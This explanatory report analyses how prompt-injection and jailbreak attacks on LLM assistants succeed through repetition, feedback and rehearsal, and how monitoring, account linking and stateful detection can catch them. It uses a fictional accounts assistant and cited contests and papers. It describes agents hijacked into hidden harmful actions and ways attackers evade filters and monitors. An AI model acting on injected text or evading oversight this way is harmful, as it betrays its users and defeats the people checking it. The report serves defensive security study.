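The objection is correct about a single administrator who controls everything, and constraining administrators requires separate measures. But most insiders have far less access. Forty people can edit Dana's payment tracker, while perhaps two can edit the system prompt and one can change the logs. An assistant that follows instructions in any internal file fails against all forty. If the company treats the tracker as untrusted text and sets a permanent rule against changing bank details, the assistant can withstand most of them.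 Both designs fail against the administrator, so the company can learn which one to choose only by testing them against an insider with less access.

RAND's approach supports this reply. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. Anthropic's security standard excludes only some insiders, so both organisations treat at least some insiders as attackers they can realistically plan to stop.

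The burden on the company is a more serious difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably reach their level 3 without fundamentally changing how they work. The levels above it may involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would be far out of proportion for an accounts department. Even level 3 requires resources that a small company may lack, such as a second qualified person to review changes to the system prompt.

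Such a company could still start with the few changes that would let someone move money. Dana's manager can approve a change to the rule on bank details without understanding the assistant's code. The software should refuse that change until the manager approves it, because someone got around xAI's review process.

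## How much repetition and feedback raise the success of an attack

If a stranger's e-mail fails to deceive Dana's assistant, a later one may succeed by luck or because the stranger learned from the failure. Limiting the number of attempts reduces both risks, whereas hiding the results only makes learning harder.

### Repetition without learning

An attacker who sends the same text *k* times, with the same chance *p* of success each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, the attacker therefore has a 10% chance of success within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 99% within 500.

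The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is no longer true if the assistant saves something from the first e-mail to its memory or if someone blocks the sender. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This is rarely true across a set of scenarios, because some harmful actions are much easier to trigger than others.

When an attack's chance of success varies between scenarios, using the average chance in the formula overstates the benefit of repetition. Suppose an attack always works in half of all scenarios and never works in the other half. The average chance is 50%, so the formula predicts 97% success after five attempts, but the actual success rate stays at 50% no matter how many times the attacker tries. The formula overstates the benefit because 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a concave function of *p*, so its average over the scenarios cannot exceed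 its value at the average *p*.

With 25 repetitions, CAISI raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. At 57% per attempt, the formula gives 82% after only two attempts. The agent often followed an instruction to download and run a malicious script, but it rarely completed the longest task, which was to mail out a user's five largest files, delete them and send a ransom demand.

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show a similar pattern over more attempts. According to second-hand accounts of Anthropic's tests, the attacker's success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. It is unclear from these accounts whether the attempts repeated one text or used different texts, so the comparison below of these figures with three invented sets of scenarios is only an illustration.

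| Attempts | Quoted figure | Every scenario breaks at 4.7% per attempt | 63% of scenarios break at 7.5%, the rest never | 55% break at 8.4%, the rest at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | None | Almost 100% | 63% | 94% |

The quoted figures rule out the first set but fit the other two about equally well. In one of those two, 37% of scenarios are completely safe, while in the other, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts succeeds in nearly all of them. Testing with only 100 attempts isn't enough to distinguish these two sets, and testing with only 10 is barely enough to distinguish any of the three.

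More recent models start from a much lower attack success rate. Schneier on Security reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be 3.0%, or 2.2% if the true starting rate was the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, so repetition again helped a little less than the formula predicts. The best model from any other developer failed in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts. Its average failure rate per attempt would be 1.2% if the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, and higher if they weren't.

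### Model internals and scores

An attacker who revises the text between attempts can do better than this, depending on what they learn from each attempt. Gradients are the most revealing kind of feedback. They helped Zhan and colleagues break defences on small models, but Nasr and colleagues considered them unreliable for attacking LLMs.

Attackers may be able to find the same weaknesses without access to the model's internals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, built a program that revises injections using only the agent's visible behaviour. They then examined the internals of one victim model, Qwen3.5-27B. In a band of middle-to-late layers, successful injections drew more of the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each earlier word influences the next. The program's revisions increased this attention even though the program couldn't observe it.

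When Chen and colleagues blocked attention to the planted text in those layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks failed, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers. The later layers therefore seem to matter, although most of the attacks still succeeded when attention there was blocked.

An attacker learns less from numerical scores than from gradients, but scores still show whether a failed attempt came close. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Dana's company might use one to decide whether to pay, query or reject each invoice. In the study, the attacker could add text to one field of a record and wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer.

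Birur and colleagues tested seven models on 240 records, taking each wrong answer in turn as the target. Nine fixed texts, each tried once, succeeded on average in 6.3% to 33.1% of cases, depending on the model. A search that used the probabilities returned by the model succeeded in 31.6% to 99.4% of cases, with a median of 17 to 72 queries per success. Running the search against all seven models cost about $32.

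The search adds phrases one at a time and keeps the versions that move the probabilities furthest towards the target answer. Services round these probabilities, so a very unlikely answer may show as 0.00 whatever the attacker adds. When that happens, the search checks whether the probability of the model's top answer is falling. If it drops from 0.93 to 0.71, the attacker knows the text is having an effect, even though the decision hasn't changed.

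It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the probabilities, because the search also made more queries than the fixed-text attacks did and tailored the wording to each record. Birur and colleagues acknowledge that only a search without probabilities at the same budget would separate these effects.

They do offer partial evidence. On one model, JEV 1.13, the search succeeded 62% of the time when the probabilities gave a usable signal from the start, and 26% when they didn't. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the figures were 89% and 88%. Even the JEV result is hard to interpret, because the signal was missing in exactly the cases where the model started out almost certain of another answer, and those decisions might have been harder to change anyway.

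Withholding the probabilities makes an attack more expensive but may not prevent it. Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface that returned only its chosen answer. They asked each question nine times and estimated each answer's probability from how often the model chose it. The attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases, compared with 88.2% when the service supplied the probabilities, and each success cost about seven times as much. The two interfaces differed in other ways, including the instructions around the question, so hiding the probabilities may not account for the whole difference.

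### Written replies

Many attackers see only what the assistant writes and does, but that can be enough to work out why an attempt failed. After each attempt, Chen and colleagues' program records whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, carried out part of it, recognised the attack or ignored it. The program adds a short explanation, such as which step the agent completed, and an LLM uses this feedback to write the next version of the attack.

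On AgentDojo, this raised attack success from 32.9% with the framework's fixed attacks to 47.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 11.6% to 17.5% on GLM-5.1. The gains were much larger on a second benchmark, InjectAgent, where fixed attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on all four models and the program succeeded 33% to 90% of the time.

Detailed explanations may account for only part of this benefit. Chen and colleagues also ran AgentVigil, an earlier program that searches through general-purpose rewordings without diagnosing failures. Across four models and two benchmarks, the newer program's overall success rate ranged from 1 percentage point below AgentVigil's to 15 points above it. Most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing roughly how well each attempt went, though the programs also differ in how they search.

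Feedback did not raise the success rate against one AgentDojo defence, which isolates tool calls from untrusted text. The fixed attacks and both programs each succeeded 0.4% of the time.

A written reply also helps an attacker less when they can't tell whether the attack has worked. Someone who asks Dana's assistant for its system prompt might receive plausible instructions that the model made up. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with three attackers that each used an LLM to revise their requests over many rounds. They attacked AREA, the paper's own defence, which adds a short learned input to keep the model's attention on an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

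The first attacker practised on system prompts it already knew, then tried its best requests on unfamiliar ones. It extracted nearly everything from the practice prompts but much less from the new prompts that AREA protected. The second attacker read the target's replies and had to guess which ones contained the real prompt. Its results improved only slightly over time.

The third attacker had the same candidate requests as the second, but chose among them by comparing the replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt had reached about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks that weren't adapted to AREA had scored between 0.13 and 0.41, depending on the model. Most of the leaked material was paraphrase, not exact wording.

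No real attacker would have the third attacker's information, since anyone who has the prompt doesn't need to extract it. But the comparison is useful because the second and third attackers had the same candidate requests. The second had already generated requests that worked better than the ones it kept, but it failed to recognise them.

Repetition can supply some of this missing information. In a separate survey of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, Yang and colleagues often couldn't get a developer to confirm that a leaked prompt was genuine. They sent the same request 10 times and looked for consistent content in at least seven replies, since an invented prompt would probably change from one reply to the next. Two researchers then checked the replies. An attacker could use the same consistency check. More than 80% of the applications in the survey leaked their prompts.

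### A few yes-or-no answers

A stranger who e-mails Dana may never see what the assistant writes. Microsoft and its partners ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, under roughly these conditions. Each entrant wrote an e-mail to a simulated user, whose assistant would read it along with other messages, and tried to make the assistant send an e-mail the user hadn't asked for.

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), entrants could not read the assistant's output, but they learned which objectives each submission had met, such as getting past the defence or triggering the e-mail tool. They also knew which defences were in place and how these worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Entrants therefore knew more than a stranger usually would, but learned far less than a full reply would have revealed.

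The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and covered 40 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium, both from 2024, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Across this phase and a shorter second one, 839 people made 461,640 attempts using about 208,000 different texts. About 29,000 of these texts triggered the tool, and only about 3,000 also got past the defences.

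Those 3,000 texts, 1.4% of the total, were enough to break nearly everything. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports that the top entrant solved 36 of the 40 combinations by himself. He built up his texts step by step, testing them as he went. He would have liked to read the replies, and remarked that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first".

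The contest also shows how persistence can reduce a defence's apparent advantage. An LLM that the organisers had instructed to flag injections caught 99.4% of them, while text classifiers caught 60% to 68%, so the classifiers missed at least 50 times as many. Yet attackers needed only five to six times as many attempts to beat the LLM as to beat the classifiers. This suggests that attackers made up much of the difference by adapting, although the two measurements may not cover the same set of attempts.

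### No feedback from the target

An attacker who learns nothing from the target can still reuse attacks that worked on other models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest against models the entrants had never attacked. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Such models had failed less than 5% of the time on older collections of attacks.

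Newer models did better against fresh attacks in the same style. Abdelnabi and colleagues used an LLM to sort the contest's successful techniques into 12 families and then generate 500 new e-mails from them, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. An attacker who sent all 500 to each model would therefore have succeeded against both without using feedback from either, though most attempts would have failed.

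Texts that an attacker has tuned closely to one system tend to lose much of their effect on another. Birur and colleagues developed texts for gpt-6-luna using the interface that returned probabilities, then sent the same texts through the chat interface. There, 28.0% of them worked, compared with a 76.5% success rate for a search run on the chat interface itself. As far as they could tell, both interfaces used the same underlying model.

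### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A larger contest with newer models, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, gave attackers much more feedback. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

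Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an e-mail about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

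Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures slightly favour the models because an attempt counted as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging. But the test was also harder on the models than most real attacks would be, because the attackers knew more than most real ones would and the organisers had asked developers to turn off their separate filters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack.

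For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is weak evidence that participants neither learned much nor ran out of ways to attack, because the totals count every successful text, including variations on attacks that had already worked, and participants could move freely between models and scenarios. A participant who had broken one scenario could keep adding to the total there without getting closer to breaking the others.

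Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Some of the shortfall probably comes from uneven effort, but it also suggests that the model was much harder to break in some scenarios than in others. Participants broke all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

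Successes on several models rose more steeply at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues tentatively attribute this to participants finding a strategy and reusing it. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks that worked on a resistant model were the most likely to work on others. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a stranger targeting Dana's company doesn't know which model the assistant uses, they would do better to practise on the most resistant model they can access.

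### Escalation within a conversation

Each attempt in the Arena began from the same prepared history and ended after the agent's next turn, which could include several tool calls. Participants could read the response and try a different text, but the agent had no record of earlier attempts. The Arena therefore does not measure how well an attacker can escalate within a conversation, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks only.

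In a continuing conversation, the chance of success can change with each message. If *pₜ* is the chance at turn *t*, given that all earlier turns have failed, the chance of success within *T* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_T).

Suppose an attacker's first message has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Five independent attempts at that rate would have about a 2.5% chance of producing at least one success. If each message instead makes the next one twice as likely to work, the chances are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the overall chance rises to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model with a very low single-turn attack success rate could still be vulnerable to a user who keeps trying.

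*MT-JailBench* tests this kind of escalation, and some methods lost part of their advantage when all methods had the same attack budget. A 10-message conversation gives the attacker 10 chances, so a fair comparison would be with 10 separate attempts. The benchmark covers jailbreaks, so its results may not apply to a stranger who plants text in an e-mail and can't reply to the assistant.

A longer conversation doesn't necessarily weaken a defence. Yang and colleagues placed a request for the system prompt at different points in conversations with three agents. With the AREA defence in place, little of the prompt leaked, regardless of when the request came. Their attacker didn't use earlier turns to build up to the request, so the experiment shows only that AREA kept working as the conversation went on.

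### Luck, learning and knowledge of the target

Most of the difference between success and failure in the Arena came from the text of the attack rather than from chance. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks. On each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had worked on that model worked on it again. If only chance had separated successful attacks from failed ones, about 0.5% of the reruns on Claude Opus 4.5 would have succeeded.

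A good attack text still works on some tries and fails on others by chance, so repetition is most useful to an attacker who already has one. In CAISI's experiments, too, tailoring an attack to the model raised success far more than repeating it did, although tailoring and repetition were tested on different tasks.

Chen and colleagues come closest to separating what an attacker learns during an attack from what the attacker knew beforehand. They developed a collection of disguises for malicious instructions from strategies used in the Arena and gave it to their program. They then attacked Qwen3.5-27B on InjectAgent with parts of the program removed.

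| What the attacker used | Agent took a harmful action | Agent stole data and sent it out |
|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction | 0% | 6% |
| A plain instruction, then revisions | 18% | 11% |
| Known disguises, without revisions | 24% | 19% |
| Known disguises and revisions | 67% | 34% |
| Known disguises, revisions and a record of all earlier attempts | 69% | 60% |

Revisions and known disguises together raised success much more than their separate gains would suggest. An attacker may learn little when a poor text fails, but small corrections can fix a text that almost works. The record of earlier attempts barely affected success at single harmful actions, but it nearly doubled success at stealing data, which required the agent to complete two steps. The record probably helped the program keep a solution to the first step while working on the second.

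Even this experiment doesn't completely isolate learning. Each revision also gives the attacker another chance, and Chen and colleagues did not include an attacker who made the same number of attempts without using the results. Some of the gain in the rows with revisions must therefore be luck, but probably not most of it, because the program averaged fewer than four revisions per target and the plain instruction never caused a harmful action in 120 cases.

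The attacker in these tests knew general techniques, but not the user's request or the system prompt. Knowing more about the particular target can add to the gains. That knowledge added roughly 20 percentage points to the success rate in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON and in Zang and colleagues' memory attacks, but nothing in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

A stranger who sees no results probably gains the most from published attacks and from practice on another system. Sending more copies helps only if the text has some chance of working. Dana's colleague can start from the same published attacks and also revise them against the company's own assistant, the combination that did best in Chen and colleagues' tests. The number of revisions the colleague can make depends partly on whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

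## Whether an attacker who tries many times is noticed

Every failed attempt on Dana's assistant gives her company a chance to notice the attacker. A fairly weak defence may be good enough if someone is watching and can shut the attacker out in time. If nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past even a much stronger defence.

### Each attempt as a race

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and exposes the attacker with probability *q*, independently of each other and of earlier attempts. The race ends on the first attempt that does either. The chance of that on any one attempt is *p* + *q* − *pq*, where subtracting *pq* avoids counting attempts that do both twice. The attacker therefore succeeds no later than detection with probability

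*p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (*p*) and a 1% chance of being detected (*q*), the attacker's chance of succeeding before detection stops them is 0.005/0.01495, or about 33%. With no risk of detection, the same attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts. The formula counts an attempt that both succeeds and is detected as a success, which is right for a payment that goes out before anyone reads the alert.

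The table keeps *p* at 0.5% and varies *q*. The last column is for an attacker who can return under a new name after each ban, up to four times.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Average attempts before success or detection | Attacker succeeds in time, one identity | Attacker succeeds in time, five identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 67 | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 10 | 5% | 22% |
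| 50% | 2 | 1% | 5% |

In practice, *p* and *q* change during an attack. *p* rises if the attacker learns from failures, and *q* can rise if the monitor keeps a history, because each attempt adds to the evidence. Detection also has to lead to action in time, since an alert that nobody reads until Monday doesn't stop attempts made over the weekend.

The company can't set *q* as high as it likes, because a more sensitive monitor also flags more innocent requests. If Dana and her colleagues make 2,000 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to look into 20 false alarms every day. After a few weeks, that person may stop looking carefully.

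### Hundreds of thousands of queries

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, shows how far an attacker can get when nobody intervenes. The institute's testers attacked filters that block harmful requests, and learned from each query only whether the filter had flagged it. They needed about 660,000 queries and $330 to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to defeat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

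Each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less, so money would hardly limit the number of attempts, but a ban could. The testers used accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The results therefore show that a filter can fail if it is the only protection and nobody acts on its flags, but not that an ordinary customer could make 660,000 queries.

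The developer can also see the attacker's one bit of feedback and count each account's flags. UK AISI advises developers to use batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

### Why linking accounts matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor detects an attacker once in every 10,000 queries on average. An attacker who makes 660,000 queries from one account is almost certain to be caught, usually long before finishing. If the attacker spreads those queries evenly over 1,000 accounts, each account makes only 660 and has a 6.4% chance of being detected. The attacker loses about 64 accounts and keeps using the other 936.

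If the first detection exposed all 1,000 accounts, the campaign would end after about 10,000 queries, an average of ten per account. The monitor is equally sensitive in both cases, and only the operator's ability to link the accounts differs.

Attackers do work at this scale. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts whose operators were collecting a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Spread over that many accounts, 660,000 queries would come to about 28 each.

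Developers try to link accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices, but a determined attacker can disguise all of these. Dana's company can link attempts by its own staff more easily, because each login belongs to a known person. But a colleague may not need many attempts. If each revision of a line in the payment tracker has a 1% chance of being noticed, the colleague can make 20 revisions with only an 18% chance of being noticed at all.

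Strangers can create a new e-mail address for every attempt, so the company would have to link their messages by content. The wording may change each time, but someone trying to divert a payment has to supply a bank account, and a repeated account number would be a useful clue.

### Stateful detection for image classifiers

Batch-level monitoring has a precedent in research on image classifiers. An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers may have to submit thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to find one that fools it, which ordinary customers seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) therefore proposed a defence that keeps a history of each account's queries.

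The detection software converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike have similar numbers. It compares a new picture with the 50 most similar ones in the account's history, and if the average distance is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The threshold is set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner counted how many accounts an attacker would lose while producing one altered picture. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. That is about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate because the monitor needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. For the same reason, an account that made only 28 queries would never trigger it.

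They then attacked their own defence by disguising the queries, for example by changing each picture's brightness. The most effective disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. It reduced detections to 97, and the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

An attacker with only one account could avoid detection by waiting for old queries to expire. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections would take more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out old ones by submitting random pictures. At 2019 prices, the extra queries would have raised the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to $1,500.

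An attacker who is banned also learns that the latest picture was too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest delaying bans to make this harder to work out, but the delay lets the attacker make a few more queries before losing the account.

Later researchers found serious weaknesses in this kind of defence. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a rival defence, points out that the original scheme clears its history after every detection. The original scheme therefore flags only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts can get through. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) then tested adaptive attacks on four stateful defences, including Blacklight. At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time against each defence, and the attacks could adapt when the defender changed the settings.

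Part of the difficulty is built into the approach, because a monitor that treats more pictures as similar catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for a broad class of these defences.

### Monitoring language models across accounts

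Similarity between requests is a poorer sign of an attack on a language model. Dana asks her assistant for nearly the same thing every week, while an attacker can divide a harmful task into requests that look harmless and unrelated. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 biosecurity questions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly and refused most of the rest. When the researchers split each question into harmless-looking parts and had a weaker model combine the answers, they got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

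A check on single requests would miss most of this, so Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recommend keeping a history for each user. That only works if the user can't easily switch accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness.
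2. Software places the request in a group with similar earlier requests from any account.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected several moderately suspicious ones, the software retrieves the most suspicious requests in the group.
4. An LLM reads these together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay. The team tested the monitor on cyberattacks that one model had split among other models working in separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack within one conversation, but only 20% of the split attacks. The new monitor caught the split attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor.

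The new monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the people attacking it reused variants of the same text in different accounts. This is encouraging for defences against repeated attacks, since someone who revises a text usually produces many similar versions. However, the attackers were members of the team, and the traffic was simulated, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A real service would have a far larger share of harmless traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as that share grew.

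Anthropic has identified at least one real attack by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite this campaign, in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against 30 targets and split the work into tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic identified the campaign only after the attackers had used the agent against their targets.

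### Innocent users who look like attackers

Khilar studied what an operator can learn when only the requests connect the accounts. The tests used real chat records, to which Khilar added 50 accounts working together to copy a model's abilities. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually related requests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

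These results are more favourable than a large service could expect, because the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that reliably detected attackers with few false alarms. Attackers who increased their activity slowly also evaded the monitors more often, because their earlier requests had become part of the monitors' baseline for normal activity.

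Ordinary users can produce the same patterns as attackers. When Khilar simulated innocent groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for real copying. Similar false alarms could occur at Dana's company at the end of each month, when many employees ask the assistant about the same unpaid invoices.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, in a fraction *π* of weeks, an innocent group behaves exactly like the attackers. A monitor that catches the attackers with probability *d* must also flag that group with probability *d*, so its false-alarm rate *α* is at least *πd*. It follows that

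*d* ≤ *α*/*π*.

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the attackers at most 5% of the time. A better algorithm won't raise that limit, so the company needs different evidence, such as payment details or the addresses people log in from.

The two kinds of evidence work well together, since a few accounts that share a credit card could lead a monitor to many others through their requests. In Khilar's tests, a monitor that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could find 96% to 100% of them from their requests. These results assume that the operator knows the campaign's size and can choose the best threshold, so a real operator would probably find fewer. The study covered model copying, not jailbreaks or injections, which may leave different patterns.

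Monitoring a single conversation can produce many false alarms. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm across messages and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. Across 6,000 conversations, it flagged 12.1% of those that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15.1% of those that didn't. The attackers had split their aims into polite requests, so the total hardly rose.

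### Defences that learn from failed attempts

An operator can also use failed attempts to strengthen the defence during an attack. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, placed a small model in front of the main one to rewrite each request. When the main model refuses a request, the defence treats it as harmful and trains the small model to make similar requests more likely to fail.

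An attacker who keeps sending variants of one text could make the small model focus too narrowly on it. Kaneko and colleagues reduce this risk by weakening any update that repeats earlier ones. They also keep retraining the model on old examples, including harmless ones, so it doesn't forget how to handle them.

They tested the defence on three models from 2024. Without it, four iterated attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62–73% of the time. The rewriting model reduced this to 40–47%, and learning during the attack reduced it further, to 23–33%. The results for Llama 3 were similar, with five attacks succeeding 30–36% of the time against the full defence.

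This defence lowers *p* without raising *q*. Nobody bans the attacker, who can keep trying, though the target becomes somewhat harder to break. A company could combine this defence with monitoring, but attack success rates of 23% or more are too high for it to be the main protection.

It is also unclear how often the defence would get in Dana's way. Kaneko and colleagues measured performance on harmless tasks by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts a good reference answer. Perplexity improved slightly, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the model refused. A wrongly refused request would also count as harmful in later training, so one mistake might lead to more. About a third of the tasks in the test were harmful, a much larger share than most companies would see.

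### Attacks that leave little to notice

An operator can't monitor attempts made outside its own system. In Zang and colleagues' memory attacks, those attempts are made on a private copy. The contest e-mails that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed had been tried on another model. In both cases, the operator sees only the finished text. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their defence cannot detect attacks prepared this way.

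Rehearsal raises *p* before the first real attempt. If a prepared e-mail has a 30% chance of deceiving Dana's assistant and *q* is still 1%, the attacker succeeds in time 98% of the time and needs only about three attempts on average, which is too few for a monitor that looks for repetition to notice.

An attacker can also send one e-mail to each of 500 companies. If *p* is 0.5% and *q* is 1%, about five companies will detect the attack, but there is a 92% chance that it will succeed against at least one. Each company sees only one odd message, but a developer whose assistant serves all 500 could see the whole series. If the developer blocked the e-mail everywhere after the first detection, the attacker's chance would fall to 33%. This assumes that the e-mails arrive one after another, because a block would come too late if they all arrived within a minute.

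Finally, a hijacked assistant may give Dana a normal-looking answer. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an attack counted only if the agent's answer looked normal. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for statistical oddities in a model's output. At first it flagged 92% of harmless outputs under realistic conditions. Comparing each output only with normal answers to the same prompt reduced this to 30%, and the monitor still caught every strong attack. But when the model carried out an injected instruction and left no trace in its answer, the monitor caught only 60% of cases.

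Dana's company would do better to examine the assistant's tool calls as well as its answers. If the assistant sends a contract to an outside address, the log can show the message even if its answer doesn't mention it. A false account number in the payment tracker is harder to spot, because the tool call that enters it looks like one that enters the right number. The company may not find out until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

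## When a defence may assume an undetected attacker without root access

Designers often assume that nobody has noticed the attacker and that the attacker lacks root access, meaning control over the systems that enforce the rules and keep the records. Both assumptions are ambiguous. "Undetected" can describe an attacker who is harder to stop or one who is easier to stop, and an attacker may have root access to one part of a pipeline but not another.

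### Two readings of "undetected"

"Undetected" can mean that the company hasn't noticed the attacker. This is a cautious assumption, because the defence has to work even though nobody has banned an account or warned Dana. A rule against changing bank details meets this requirement, because the software blocks the change whether or not anyone suspects an attack.

"Undetected" can also mean that the attacker holds back to avoid notice. Such an attacker makes fewer attempts, which favours the defender. A claim that a defence stops "an undetected attacker" could therefore rest on a demanding test or an easy one.

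*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed the covert adversary, an attacker who will cheat but doesn't want the other parties to find out. The paper studies cryptographic protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute something together. Earlier protocols either assumed that everyone followed the rules, which gave weak protection, or allowed for any behaviour, which made them slow. The covert adversary is a middle case between these two assumptions. Aumann and Lindell's protocols have a deterrence factor *ε*, which means that if a way of cheating would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties detect it with probability at least *εp*.

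This guarantee doesn't prevent cheating. Aumann and Lindell also define a stricter version, in which a cheater gains nothing if the others detect the cheating. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Dana's company faces the same choice. If its software holds a suspicious payment until someone reviews it, an attacker the reviewer catches gets nothing, but if the software pays first and raises an alert afterwards, the money may already be gone.

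An employee who will accept at most a 5% total risk of detection can make five attempts if each carries a 1% chance of detection. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, they succeed before detection about 2.4% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who continues until they succeed or are detected. If the chance of detection is only 0.1% per attempt, the employee can make 51 attempts and succeeds 22% of the time. Caution lowers the chance of success much less when the attacker has rehearsed. With a text that works 30% of the time and a 1% chance of detection per attempt, an attacker limited to five attempts succeeds before detection about 82% of the time.

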